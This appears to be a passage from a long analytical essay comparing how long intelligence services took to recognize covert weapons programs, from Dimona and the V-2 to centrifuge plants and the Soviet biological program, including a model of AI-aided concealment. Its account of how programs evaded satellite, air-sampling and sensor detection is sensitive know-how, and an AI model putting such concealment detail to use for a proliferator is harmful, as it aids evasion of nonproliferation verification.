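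For the next seven years US analysts declined to say that North Korea wanted a bomb. In 1985 they reported seeing no plant for extracting plutonium from the spent fuel and no work on an explosive device. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty that December, and the CIA took this as a sign of peaceful intent. In October 1986 its analysts thought it unlikely that a country would put a mainly military reactor at a known research center. In May 1988 they had "no evidence" of a weapons effort but could not rule one out.

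Then, in December 1991, an assessment referred to North Korea's "nuclear weapons program" as fact. Froscher, a retired CIA analyst who worked on the issue, found no new technical evidence in the released papers to explain the change. Several sources date the first concerns about a plutonium extraction plant to 1987 or earlier, and at least one report dates North Korea's tests of high explosives to 1988.

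The lag from start to recognition was therefore about three to five years for the reactor and 11 to 13 years for the weapons program. The first figure is better for comparison with the other sites because it measures how long analysts took to work out what was being built. The second depends on how much proof analysts wanted before they would name a motive. They had applied a different standard to Israel, treating Dimona's secrecy and remote location as strong evidence of a military purpose.

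### Al Kibar

Syria began building a reactor in its eastern desert, near the Euphrates, probably in 2001. North Korea helped, and the design followed that of its own reactor at Yongbyon. US intelligence officials described the discovery in April 2008, in *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor*.

In 2001, intelligence officials obtained information that pointed to dealings between North Korean nuclear officials and senior Syrians, probably going back to 1997. By 2003 they judged that the dealings were probably nuclear-related, but did not know what the two countries were working on or where. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project somewhere in the Dayr az Zawr region. Analysts searched satellite images of the area and found a large unidentified building.

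By then the most revealing stage of construction was over. The only good older images the analysts found showed the building already complete on the outside. Syria had put up thin outer walls and a false roof to hide an outline much like Yongbyon's. It had also run the cooling water through buried pipes and tanks, and the building had no visible cooling system, ventilation or power lines of the kind analysts expect at a reactor.

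In spring 2007 the United States obtained dozens of handheld photographs taken inside and outside the building during its construction. Later press accounts say that Israeli agents had copied them from a Syrian official's computer; the American briefers declined to say where they came from. The photographs showed a steel-lined reactor vessel and the same pattern of fuel and control-rod openings as at Yongbyon. Analysts matched the windows, doors and holes in the walls to the satellite images to show that both showed the same building.

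The United States recognized the site as a reactor that spring, between five and six and a half years after construction began. The 2003 judgment does not count as recognition, because analysts could not yet say what the activity was. Officials thought the reactor could have started at any time from early August 2007, although weeks or months of testing were more likely. Israel bombed it on 6 September, before Syria had loaded any fuel. The United States therefore had only about three to five months of warning before the earliest date the reactor could have run.

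The officials had high confidence that the building was a reactor. They believed it was for weapons, since they could think of no other use for it, but they had low confidence in this because they had found no plant for extracting the plutonium and no work on a bomb. Such a plant would be hard to find. Schoeppner (2018), in *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing*, writes that a state could convert an ordinary factory into one, in theory within four to six months, with no sign visible from above. Extraction releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that is hard to capture. The air already contains so much of it, however, that an inspector would need about 50 random air samples a day to cover a country the size of China with 90 percent certainty, and about 150 a day to catch a small plant.

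### The V-2

The German army succeeded in building the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, before any foreign government recognized what it was doing. The army and air force chose Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast, as the site for a test center in spring 1936 and began building there that year.

In November 1939 an anonymous letter about German weapons reached the British embassy in Oslo. The writer, whom historians later identified as Hans Ferdinand Mayer, a physicist at Siemens, described army work on large rockets. In a separate passage, he named Peenemünde as a test site for guided weapons. Many British officials suspected a hoax. R. V. Jones, who ran scientific intelligence for the Air Ministry, took the letter seriously and kept a copy, but nobody investigated Peenemünde.

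A British pilot photographed the site by chance in May 1942. Interpreters noticed heavy construction and odd circular earthworks, could not explain them and filed the pictures. The first successful V-2 flight followed on 3 October 1942.

Agents' reports of a long-range rocket began to reach London that December. In March 1943 hidden microphones in a British prison camp recorded a captured German general talking about large rockets he had seen under development. In April the government put a junior minister, Duncan Sandys, in charge of an inquiry, and the air force photographed Peenemünde repeatedly. On 18 June, Jones spotted a rocket lying on a railway wagon in one of the new pictures, and sharper pictures followed within a week. A cabinet committee accepted the threat on 29 June, although Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, argued that the objects might be dummies.

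British recognition came about seven years after construction began and between eight and nine months after the first successful flight. It preceded the first V-2 attack on London, in September 1944, by more than 14 months. The rocket could fly over the sea by then, but it was still far from being a usable weapon.

British analysts had also never seen a ballistic missile. Several experts assumed that a rocket with that range would burn solid fuel, like the rockets they knew, and so would weigh 60 tons or more. The analysts looked for a giant projectile and a launcher to match. The V-2 weighed about 13 tons, burned alcohol and liquid oxygen, and needed little more than a flat piece of ground to launch.

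### Cuba

The Soviet missile bases in Cuba went up much faster than the other sites. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev decided in late May 1962 to send nuclear missiles to Cuba, and US analysts identified them nearly five months later, on 15 October. *The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (Holland, 2005) shows that the United States caused much of the delay.

On 10 August, John McCone, the director of the CIA, raised the possibility that the Soviets would put nuclear missiles in Cuba. He reasoned that the Soviet Union was behind in nuclear missiles and would want to catch up cheaply. After a U-2 found SA-2 sites on 29 August, he argued that the Soviets had put them there to keep American planes from seeing something else. Almost nobody agreed with him, since Moscow had already sent the same antiaircraft missile to other client states. McCone was right, but his warning doesn't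 count as recognition under the coding rules because he was guessing and his agency's analysts disagreed.

The 29 August flight also photographed San Cristóbal, in the west, where missile crews would soon arrive. Its photographs showed no construction there. One more U-2 crossed the island on 5 September. On 10 September the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, and the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, met CIA officials to discuss the risks of the flights. The Soviets had shot down a U-2 in 1960, another had just strayed into Soviet airspace, and China had brought one down the day before. Rusk feared an international uproar if Cuba shot one down. The officials agreed to replace the next long flight with four short ones, two offshore and two over small parts of central and eastern Cuba.

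Bad weather made this worse. The CIA canceled flights when forecasters expected more than 25 percent cloud cover, and it was hurricane season, so the four flights took weeks. No U-2 photographed western Cuba between 5 September and 14 October. Recognizable missile equipment reached the San Cristóbal area on 17 or 18 September.

On 19 September the intelligence agencies issued an estimate that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put such missiles in Cuba. They assumed that if it did, it would wait until the SA-2 defenses were complete. Few people outside the government knew enough to correct them. According to War on the Rocks' *Discovering Soviet Missiles in Cuba*, Senator Kenneth Keating, a Republican, had claimed on 31 August that there might be Soviet rocket installations on the island. He refused to give McCone his evidence, and many officials dismissed the claim as election politics.

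McCone was on his honeymoon in France for most of September and learned the extent of the restrictions only when he returned. In early October he saw a map showing how much of Cuba nobody had photographed for a month, and he took it to a meeting on 4 October to demand that full flights resume. The State Department won several more days for a study of alternatives. Even then, McCone got only a shortened flight over western Cuba, as *Cuban Missile Crisis Redux* (2013) describes. Kent, whose office had drafted the September estimate, records in *The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962* (1972) that Major Richard Heyser began the flight at 7:37 a.m. on 14 October. Interpreters identified the missiles the next day.

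Holland concludes that the restrictions delayed discovery by nearly a month. The delay could not have been longer, since there was nothing recognizable to photograph before 17 September. If the earlier schedule of two flights a month had continued in clear weather, a U-2 would probably have crossed western Cuba by about 2 October at the latest. The restrictions therefore delayed discovery by two to four weeks, though hurricanes might have caused part of that delay anyway. Heitchue (2022) writes that the Soviet crews made no attempt to hide the sites from above, even though they knew about the U-2.

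Those weeks took up almost all the available warning. US analysts judged at the time that the first launchers could fire from about 18 October, three days after the discovery, and that all 24 medium-range launchers were ready by the 28th, 13 days after it. A two-week delay would have mattered little at Dimona, but a five-month project leaves no time for one. Even with the photographs, the CIA never definitively located the nuclear warheads, although President Kennedy asked about them repeatedly, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Photographs That Prevented World War III*.

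### The Krasnoyarsk radar

Under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union could build new radars for early warning of missile attack only along their borders, facing outward. In about 1979, the Soviet Union began building one near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, hundreds of kilometers from any border. US analysts identified it in satellite photographs in July 1983, about four years after construction began. The building was far too large to hide, but the treaty may have helped to delay its discovery, since analysts had little reason to search the middle of Siberia for a radar that was allowed only along the border.

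Moscow claimed that the radar was for tracking satellites. The two governments argued over it until October 1989, when the Soviet foreign minister admitted that it broke the treaty. The radar never went into operation.

### The lags

The table gives the lag for each site, calculated from the dates above. Recognition means recognition by the US government, except for the V-2, where it means recognition by the British government. A reactor's capability date is when it first ran.

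| Site | Program start | Capability date | Recognition date | Start-to-recognition lag | Capability-to-recognition lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimona | October 1957 | Late 1963 | 2–8 December 1960 | About 3 years 2 months | About −3 years |
| Yongbyon reactor | About 1979–80 | August 1985 to early 1986 | April 1984 | About 3 to 5 years | −1 year 4 months to −1 year 9 months |
| Al Kibar | Probably 2001 | Never ran; could have from August 2007 | Spring 2007 | 5 to 6½ years | About −3 to −5 months |
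| V-2 | Spring 1936 | 3 October 1942 | 18–29 June 1943 | About 7 years | +8 to 9 months |
| Missiles in Cuba | Late May 1962 | About 18–28 October 1962 | 15 October 1962 | Nearly 5 months | −3 to −13 days |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | About 1979 | Never ran | July 1983 | About 4 years | Negative, length unknown |

The lag from start to recognition did not shrink steadily as cameras improved. Analysts with satellites took longer to recognize Al Kibar in 2007 than analysts with U-2s and attachés' cameras took to recognize Dimona in 1960. Syria had learned what analysts look for in satellite images, and it had the advantage of a small building in an empty desert.

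## Uranium enrichment plants

Syria had to disguise its reactor because any analyst who knew North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon might recognize the shape. A centrifuge plant is much easier to hide because it fits in an ordinary industrial building, gives off little heat and leaks almost nothing. Foreign governments have usually learned of these plants from their owners' purchases or from informants.

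### Why a centrifuge plant leaves so little trace

Enrichment was once as conspicuous as plutonium production. During the Second World War, the United States built a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that used gaseous diffusion, in which compressors push uranium hexafluoride through porous barriers and the lighter molecules pass slightly more often. Kemp, in a 2014 article excerpted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), writes that the plant employed about 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres under one roof and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, he writes, a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that would fit in a school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and make enough material for one bomb a year.

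The difference comes from how much each step of the process achieves. Going from natural uranium to 90 percent uranium-235 means raising the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 from about 0.0072 to 9, which is about 1,250-fold. If each stage of a plant multiplies the ratio by a factor α, the number of stages is at least

N = ln(1,250) / ln(α)

*The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) gives the separation factor α as at most 1.004 for gaseous diffusion and 1.2 to 1.5 for a centrifuge. At those values, diffusion needs about 1,800 stages, while centrifuges with an α of 1.2 need about 40. Every diffusion stage also needs large compressors, which turn electricity into heat.

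A diffusion plant uses about 10,000 watts per square meter of floor. A typical centrifuge plant uses about 160, roughly as much as a restaurant kitchen or other food business, so an infrared satellite cannot pick it out. Most of the centrifuge plant's pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so a crack lets air in and very little gas out. Wood and colleagues conclude that nobody could detect the leaks from more than a few kilometers away.

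Such a sensor, like a camera, helps only someone who already knows roughly where the plant is. According to *Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, a plant of 1,000 machines would need about 200 kilowatts and 500 square meters, slightly more than the area of a basketball court. One-meter-resolution satellite images show the production areas of Pakistan's plant at Kahuta, but only to analysts who know to look there.

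### Pakistan

In 1972, after Pakistan lost a war with India, its president, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, secretly decided to seek nuclear weapons. The following year Pakistan began negotiating to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium from spent reactor fuel. The US focused on that plant for the next five years.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, copied centrifuge designs from Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment consortium, while working for one of its contractors in the Netherlands. He returned to Pakistan in December 1975 and took charge of a new laboratory in July 1976, which later built the Kahuta plant near Islamabad. The Kahuta program therefore started between those two dates.

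The Dutch suspected Khan of spying in 1975, before he left the Netherlands. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister at the time, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands not to arrest him. If so, the United States had its first clue before the program began, though a suspicion about Khan was not yet an assessment of what Pakistan was building.

Documents in the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010) show how firmly US analysts assumed that Pakistan would use plutonium for a bomb. In 1974 the intelligence agencies accepted that a country might try to build centrifuges in secret. They thought it "highly unlikely" that it could do so without leaving some indication, but did not discuss whether the indication might come too late. On 26 April 1978 the CIA concluded, in a study that did not cover enrichment, that even a very crude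 Pakistani device was "probably many years away". Khan later said that his team had first enriched uranium 22 days earlier, on 4 April.

His purchases exposed him. Centrifuges need inverters, which convert mains electricity to the high frequencies that drive the motors. Pakistan bought some from the British operations of Emerson Electric, an American company. The New York Times dated the purchase to 1977 and reported that Pakistan then tried to buy more, according to the archive entry *Pages 3-4 from FCO 96952* (2023). Inverters were not on the list of nuclear goods that exporting countries had agreed to control, because textile mills and other factories use them too. British officials took months to treat the matter as serious and were too late to stop one shipment.

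The Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981* includes papers from September 1978, when the State Department was preparing to tell Congress that Pakistan was "shopping around" for centrifuge technology but would face enormous problems in developing it. On 1 November Britain shared an assessment that the inverters Pakistan was buying piecemeal were for a plant to make weapons-grade uranium. On 4 November the United States told 12 governments that Pakistan was trying to buy inverters for a centrifuge plant. The range for American recognition starts on that date because the United States was already acting on the judgment. It ends on 18 January 1979, when the national intelligence officer for proliferation warned an interagency group that Pakistan might already have the main missing parts for a plant.

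Recognition therefore came between 2 years 4 months and 3 years 1 month after the program started. This was seven to nine months after Khan first enriched uranium, by the date he gave, but several years before Kahuta could supply a bomb. The public learned of the plant from the press in spring 1979.

By January American officials knew a good deal. Saunders and Pickering (1979), in *Pakistan's Nuclear Program*, told the secretary of state that Pakistan was reportedly running small numbers of centrifuges, planned to install 7,000 and had begun constructing the buildings. They wrote that most of this information came from other countries' intelligence. On 24 January the US ambassador showed Pakistan's ruler, General Zia, satellite photographs of Kahuta. Zia called the charge ridiculous and offered to let experts inspect any site, but his foreign ministry later withdrew the offer.

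The analysts then overestimated Pakistan's progress, thinking it had probably acquired all the critical technology. It lacked the Dutch designs that stop a centrifuge from vibrating until it crashes, so Khan's team had to solve that problem itself.

New evidence may yet show that the United States noticed earlier. Intelligence from 1977 about Pakistani attempts to import components surfaced in early 1979, and nobody has said who had seen it before then. According to *Maintain Impediments* (Burr, 2019), it remains unclear how and when the Carter administration learned of Khan's espionage. Burr also told DefenceTalk that a 1978 US report that might have helped clarify this was missing, and that he feared someone had destroyed it.

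### The Khan network and Libya

Once Kahuta was running, Khan began selling old Pakistani centrifuge parts and drawings abroad through suppliers in several countries. Iran received its first parts in 1987, and Libya bought a whole program. Iraq turned Khan down because it feared a trap.

Libya had tried before and failed. In the 1980s, US analysts blamed poor leadership and incoherent planning, and thought Libya was "highly unlikely" to have a nuclear weapon within ten years, according to the National Security Archive's *China May Have Helped Pakistan Nuclear Weapons Design, Newly Declassified Intelligence Indicates* (2013). Their forecast was correct, but their reasoning depended on what Libyan engineers could do, and Khan offered to do much of the work for them. Libya later told inspectors that it decided to revive its program in July 1995 and received its first 20 complete centrifuges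 in 1997.

The network supplied its customers with technology they could not have developed, but anyone who penetrated it could learn about several buyers at once. British and American agencies had penetrated it by about 2000. According to the British government's 2004 review of its intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, led by Lord Butler, the Joint Intelligence Committee noted in April 2000 that the network was supplying enrichment equipment to a customer in the Middle East that it thought was Libya. By July 2002 the committee, which agrees assessments across the British agencies, judged the network central to Libya's nuclear weapons program.

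British recognition therefore came roughly two to seven years after the Libyan program began. The public did not learn of the program until much later. In October 2003, German and Italian authorities diverted the BBC China, a ship carrying thousands of centrifuge parts to Libya. That December, Libya announced it was giving up the program, which had not enriched any uranium. Khan confessed on television in February 2004 but later retracted his confession.

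The agencies knew about Libya's program at least 15 months before the cargo was seized, so dating its detection to the seizure overstates the lag. They kept quiet because an early arrest would have exposed their sources and left much of the network intact.

### Iran

Iran's program ran for about 15 years before the public heard of it. The first blueprints and components arrived in 1987, according to Iran's later statements to the IAEA. Purchases by Sharif University in Tehran drew suspicion in the early 1990s, but IAEA officials who visited Iranian sites in 1992 found nothing wrong. Iran later admitted that it had tested centrifuges with small amounts of uranium hexafluoride in 1999 and 2002.

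Around 2000, Iran began building a large plant with underground halls near the town of Natanz. On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, named the site at a press conference in Washington and described it as a plant for making reactor fuel. In December the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, published satellite photographs of the site and identified it as a probable centrifuge plant. Iran confirmed in February 2003 that it was building two such plants, a pilot and a full-scale one.

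Nobody outside the agencies knows when they first recognized Natanz, because no government has released a dated assessment. According to later press accounts, American and Israeli intelligence found the site before the opposition group named it. Some accounts also claim that Israel gave the group its information, which would fit the group's mistake about what the building was for. The record supports only an upper limit of about three years from the start of construction to recognition. Natanz was still far from working then, and first produced enriched uranium in April 2006.

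The record is better for Fordow, a smaller plant that Iran built inside a mountain near Qom. Iran later told the IAEA that it started work there in the second half of 2007, but satellite photographs showed construction in 2006 and some activity before that.

President Barack Obama and the leaders of Britain and France disclosed the plant on 25 September 2009. Four days earlier, Iran had told the IAEA in a brief letter that it was building a second enrichment plant. American officials said they had watched the site for several years but had become confident only earlier that year that it was for centrifuges. The CIA's director said the site was first spotted in 2006.

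Most of the lag at Fordow thus fell between governments noticing the site and understanding its purpose, since a tunnel could also have led to a missile store or a command post. Governments recognized it as an enrichment plant one to three years after construction began, depending on whose start date is correct, and the public heard up to nine months later. Fordow first enriched uranium in December 2011, so those governments had two to three years of warning.

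Finding a plant does not guarantee much warning of a bomb. Each centrifuge holds only a few grams of gas, and operators can flush it in less than an hour. Wood and colleagues explain that the owners of a plant making reactor fuel can feed its product back through the same machines and start converting it to weapons-grade uranium within days. With a large enough plant, a state could have material for a bomb before other governments agreed on what to do.

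### North Korea

In October 2002, US officials visiting Pyongyang accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment program. The Congressional Research Service's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* records that the officials also named Pakistan as a key supplier. The CIA told Congress the following month that it had been suspicious for several years but had only recently obtained clear evidence. It said the program began in about 2000 and warned that a plant under construction could produce enough uranium for two or more weapons a year by the middle of the decade.

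Other accounts put the first Pakistani help in the late 1990s. American recognition therefore came two to five years after the start.

The analysts had correctly identified a North Korean enrichment program but could not find the plant. In 2007 a senior intelligence official told the Senate that the agencies had only moderate confidence that North Korea was pursuing enrichment on an industrial scale. In mid-2008, Wood and colleagues wrote that investigators had reportedly found traces of highly enriched uranium on North Korean documents but that no evidence of a plant had emerged.

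North Korea ended the search itself on 12 November 2010, when it showed a hall of about 2,000 centrifuges to a small group of Americans. The group included Siegfried Hecker, a Stanford professor and former director of the Los Alamos laboratory. The hall was at Yongbyon, a site US satellites had been photographing for decades, and Hecker's hosts told him they had started work on it in April 2009. An account on the website of Decision Sciences, a detector maker, treats this as a clear failure of detection. Secret assessments might show otherwise, but none has been released, so the lag for the hall is at most one year and seven months. North Korea may have run an earlier plant elsewhere, since its engineers are unlikely to have filled a hall with 2,000 machines on their first attempt.

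Across these programs, purchases were better evidence of a country's aims than of its progress. Alex Bollfrass, a political scientist who compared American, British and German estimates from the Cold War, reports a similar pattern in Good Authority. He found that American and British estimates were correct well over 90 percent of the time, but were typically less accurate for programs that relied heavily on imports. He calls this counterintuitive, since an international supply chain should be easier to watch than a domestic one. When analysts erred after 1960, they underestimated a program about ten times as often as they overestimated it.

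### Iraq's electromagnetic program

Iraq began enriching uranium in about 1982 with electromagnetic separators, which use large magnets to bend a beam of uranium ions so that the lighter ones land in a different place. Most countries had abandoned the method as wasteful decades before, and foreign analysts were not looking for it. International inspectors uncovered the program with a defector's help in June and July 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War.

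### The dates compared

The table lists the lags, calculated from the dates above. Recognition means recognition by the US government, or by the British government in Libya's case.

| Program | Program start | First enriched uranium | Recognition | Public disclosure | Start-to-recognition lag | Capability-to-recognition lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, electromagnetic | About 1982 | By early 1990 | June–July 1991 | July 1991 | About 9 years | At least +1 year |
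| Pakistan, Kahuta | December 1975 to July 1976 | April 1978, on Khan's account | November 1978 to January 1979 | Spring 1979 | 2 years 4 months to 3 years 1 month | +7 to 9 months |
| Iran, whole program | 1987 | Tests of 1999–2002 | Not published; by late 2002 | August 2002 | At most about 15 years | At most about +3 years |
| Iran, Natanz | About 2000 | April 2006 | Not published; by late 2002 | August 2002 | At most about 3 years | At least −3 years |
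| Iran, Fordow | 2006 or 2007 | December 2011 | Early to mid-2009 | September 2009 | 1 to 3 years | −2 to −3 years |
| Libya | 1995–97 | Never | April 2000 to July 2002 | December 2003 | 2 to 7 years | Negative, length unknown |
| North Korea, whole program | Late 1990s to 2000 | Unknown | By October 2002 | October 2002 | 2 to 5 years | Unknown |
| North Korea, Yongbyon hall | April 2009 | By November 2010 | Not published; by November 2010 | November 2010 | At most 1 year 7 months | Unknown |

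For Natanz, "at least −3 years" means three or more years of warning. The two Iranian entries differ so much because enrichment work can go on in workshops for a decade before it needs a large building. The first entry is better for judging how long Iran kept a secret, and the second is better for comparing Natanz with Dimona.

### Why sensors have not closed the gap

Detection in the centrifuge cases depended on informants, foreign intelligence services and purchase records, and satellites mostly confirmed a location afterwards. Physicists have tried for years to develop a sensor that could detect a plant without a tip.

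In *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols Produced by UF6*, Kemp (2008) suggested searching for the plants that convert uranium into hexafluoride, because these may be easier to detect than the centrifuges they supply. Hexafluoride that leaks into the air forms a dust called uranyl fluoride, which detectors could look for. MIT News reported in 2018 that Kemp hoped to develop cheap, solar-powered detectors that could be spread around a country, though the sensor did not yet exist. After an alarm, analysts would use weather records to trace the dust back to a few city blocks, and inspectors could then ask to look inside.

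Kemp reviewed the field in *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016) and found that nobody had deployed a robust detection system. His reasons included cost, weak detectors and uncertainty about how large the signals are. The most serious is that simple countermeasures can defeat the sensors, because a builder who knows what a sensor measures can filter it out. Kemp therefore concluded that long-term verification of nuclear agreements will have to rely on other methods.

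Commercial satellites now photograph much of the world daily in high resolution, and newer ones carry thermal sensors. Governments use software to search shipping and financial records for suspicious purchases. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes these advances and suggests that thermal satellites could reveal enrichment plants as well as reactors. That is doubtful for centrifuge plants, which produce little heat. The paper notes that automatic detection from thermal images remains difficult because builders deliberately hide the signs, and that inspectors may leave a promising algorithm unused for years while officials argue over validation and sovereignty.

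### A model of hiding against finding

Allison and Herzog mainly ask whether AI will improve states' ability to build enrichment plants in secret faster than it improves governments' ability to detect them. They use P to score the technology that helps a state build in secret, including AI that replaces scarce experts and 3D printers that make centrifuge parts, and D to score the technology for detecting it. They start P at 20 and D at 50 because they take the consensus to be that detection is well ahead.

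P then grows along an S-shaped curve toward a ceiling of 120:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

where t is in years and g sets the speed. The slow scenario, in which AI levels off, has g = 0.23, which they describe as doubling about every three years. The middle one has g = 0.33, or about every 25 months. The fast one has g = 1.19, or about every seven months. D rises in jumps, by 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven, because governments tend to upgrade their detectors after a crisis. The chance that detectors catch a secret program is

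0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4(P − D)))

Under this function, the share of programs caught falls from 98 percent when detectors lead by 10 points to 12 percent when they trail by 10. Detection therefore depends almost entirely on when P overtakes D, which happens after about 6.3 years in the slow scenario, 4.4 in the middle one and 1.1 in the fast one.

Allison and Herzog assume 0.05 secret attempts a year, or one every 20 years. About nine in ten go undetected once P overtakes D, so the expected number of successes over a decade is roughly 0.045 times the years left after that crossover. This comes to 0.17 in the slow scenario, 0.26 in the middle one and 0.40 in the fast one. They then test a crash program that improves detectors by 12, 10 and 10 points in years one, three and six. It cuts the risk almost to zero in the slow scenario and halves it in the middle one. In the fast scenario it lowers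 the risk from 0.40 to 0.39, because it delays the crossover by only about four months.

If states also attempt more bombs once they see that detection is failing, the expected number of successes over ten years in the fast scenario is 1.44, or 0.90 with the crash program. Allison and Herzog conclude that if concealment improves that quickly, governments would gain more from restricting the technology, or from reducing states' reasons to want a bomb, than from better detectors.

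Allison and Herzog call the model a way to structure the problem rather than a forecast, and its inputs are weak. The starting lead of 30 points covers all nuclear programs, but Kemp's review suggests that detectors have a much smaller lead over centrifuge plants, if any. With a lead of 10 points, concealment would overtake detection within about three years even in the slow scenario. The attempt rate rests partly on a count of programs uncovered since 1991, which leaves out any that nobody has found. One reported result also looks wrong. They write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but under their formula the risk would fall by only about 6 percent.

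They also have no case in which AI helped a state hide an enrichment plant. They cite Montgomery, a skeptic who argued in 2025 that weak institutions and a lack of hands-on knowledge would keep states from using new tools well, as had happened with earlier ones. They reply that AI differs because it is commercially widespread and can supply some of that knowledge. Neither side can yet cite a program that settles the question.

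New manufacturing methods may matter sooner. 3D-printing rotors from maraging steel, a very strong alloy, could let a state make parts it now has to import. Purchases exposed Pakistan's program and a shared supplier exposed Libya's, so a state that made its own parts would remove what has been the most useful clue. It would still need uranium, a conversion plant and dozens of people who know the building's purpose.

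## Biological weapons programs

Enriching uranium takes tonnes of ore and machines that few companies make, but a biological weapons program needs neither. The Soviet Union rebuilt its program in the early 1970s, and foreign governments took about 16 years to understand how large it was. Iraq and South Africa hid smaller programs for years.

### Why there is so little to see

Biological weapons are bacteria, viruses or toxins prepared to injure people, animals or crops. A bacterium that divides every half hour has about a million descendants after ten hours, so technicians can grow a large batch from a single vial, and a state that destroys its stock can grow another.

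Biological weapons programs use the same equipment and kinds of scientists as makers of vaccines, antibiotics and biological pesticides. The equipment is mainly fermenters, which are closed tanks of warm nutrient broth. Vaccine researchers also need live strains of the pathogens they study. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, writes that Soviet scientists often did offensive and defensive work in the same institutes. The defensive work was real. Scientists at the military institute in Kirov, for example, developed anthrax vaccines for livestock and soldiers. A satellite photograph of such an institute can show that it is a laboratory but not what it is for, and even a visitor inside has to judge its purpose.

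Tests are equally hard to observe, because a cloud of microbes makes no seismic shock and leaves no radioactive debris for aircraft to collect. The Soviet military tested biological weapons in the open air on Vozrozhdeniye, an island in the Aral Sea. In the early 1970s smallpox virus drifted from a test there to a research ship, and an infected scientist carried the disease to the port of Aralsk, where several people died. Researchers abroad first described the outbreak in detail about 30 years later.

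### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s the program was stagnating. Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed modern genetics for decades, and few Soviet microbiologists understood it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership, argued that genetic engineering could produce new weapons. Former weapons scientists told Zilinskas and his co-author, Milton Leitenberg, that Ovchinnikov had little interest in weapons and mainly wanted money and influence. The government approved the plan sometime between 1969 and 1971 and issued a formal decree in 1973.

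The United States renounced biological weapons in November 1969. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans their development, production and transfer, in April 1972, and the treaty took effect in March 1975. According to University of Maryland slides (2013) that summarize Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history of the Soviet program, American and Soviet negotiators had removed the verification provisions from the original British draft. The treaty therefore gave inspectors no right to visit Soviet laboratories.

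The new work went mainly to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization with about 45 facilities. About 15 percent of its work was civilian, which served as cover. Staff without clearance were told only about the civilian work. Others were told that they were doing secret defensive research, and only a small group knew the truth. At Vector, the virus institute in Siberia, 30 of 4,200 employees had the highest clearance. Many of the rest probably guessed, as one senior Biopreparat scientist later remarked, but few could have given firm evidence to a foreign intelligence service.

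The United States may also have misled Moscow. In testimony printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), Leitenberg said that after 1969 the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell the Soviets that a secret American program was continuing. The government stopped this in mid-1971. It is unclear whether the story influenced the Soviet decision, since the Soviet leadership documents that Leitenberg and Zilinskas obtained do not mention it.

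### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979 an anthrax epidemic killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. A military microbiology institute known as Compound 19 was in the south of the city.

The declassified American file on the outbreak, collected and annotated in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), starts about six months later. In October 1979 a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt with links to Soviet émigrés printed a short item about a germ accident. On 15 October the CIA reported rumors of 40 to 60 deaths and noted that the city had a suspected biological warfare installation. Its analysts considered the evidence insufficient, partly because they would have been surprised if the Soviets handled such an agent without an effective vaccine or antidote.

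As more reports arrived, analysts looked again at satellite images and intercepted communications from that spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19 and signs that the Soviet defense minister had visited. On 3 March 1980 the US military's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) wrote that "the evidence points strongly to an illegal store of biological agents" and probably to weapons development or production. Under the coding rules, this is the recognition date for an illegal Soviet program, though the assessment covered only one site.

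Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. This was believable because anthrax was common among livestock in the region, and veterinarians had reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to review its evidence, and he was unconvinced. The deaths had continued for nearly two months, so CIA analysts had proposed that the first victims inhaled spores and later ones ate infected meat. Meselson pointed out that there was no evidence of intestinal anthrax, and that most of the agency's sources were repeating what Soviet doctors had told them. An American professor who had been living in the city had noticed nothing unusual.

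In a 1982 estimate, US intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviets had supplied fungal toxins, known as "yellow rain", for attacks in Southeast Asia. Investigators, including Meselson, later found the charge unsubstantiated, and according to the University of Maryland slides, the Soviet program never produced such toxins. The episode gave outside scientists more reason to doubt what the same agencies told them about Sverdlovsk. When Soviet physicians presented autopsy material in the United States in 1988, Meselson called their account plausible, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

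### How epidemiologists traced the source

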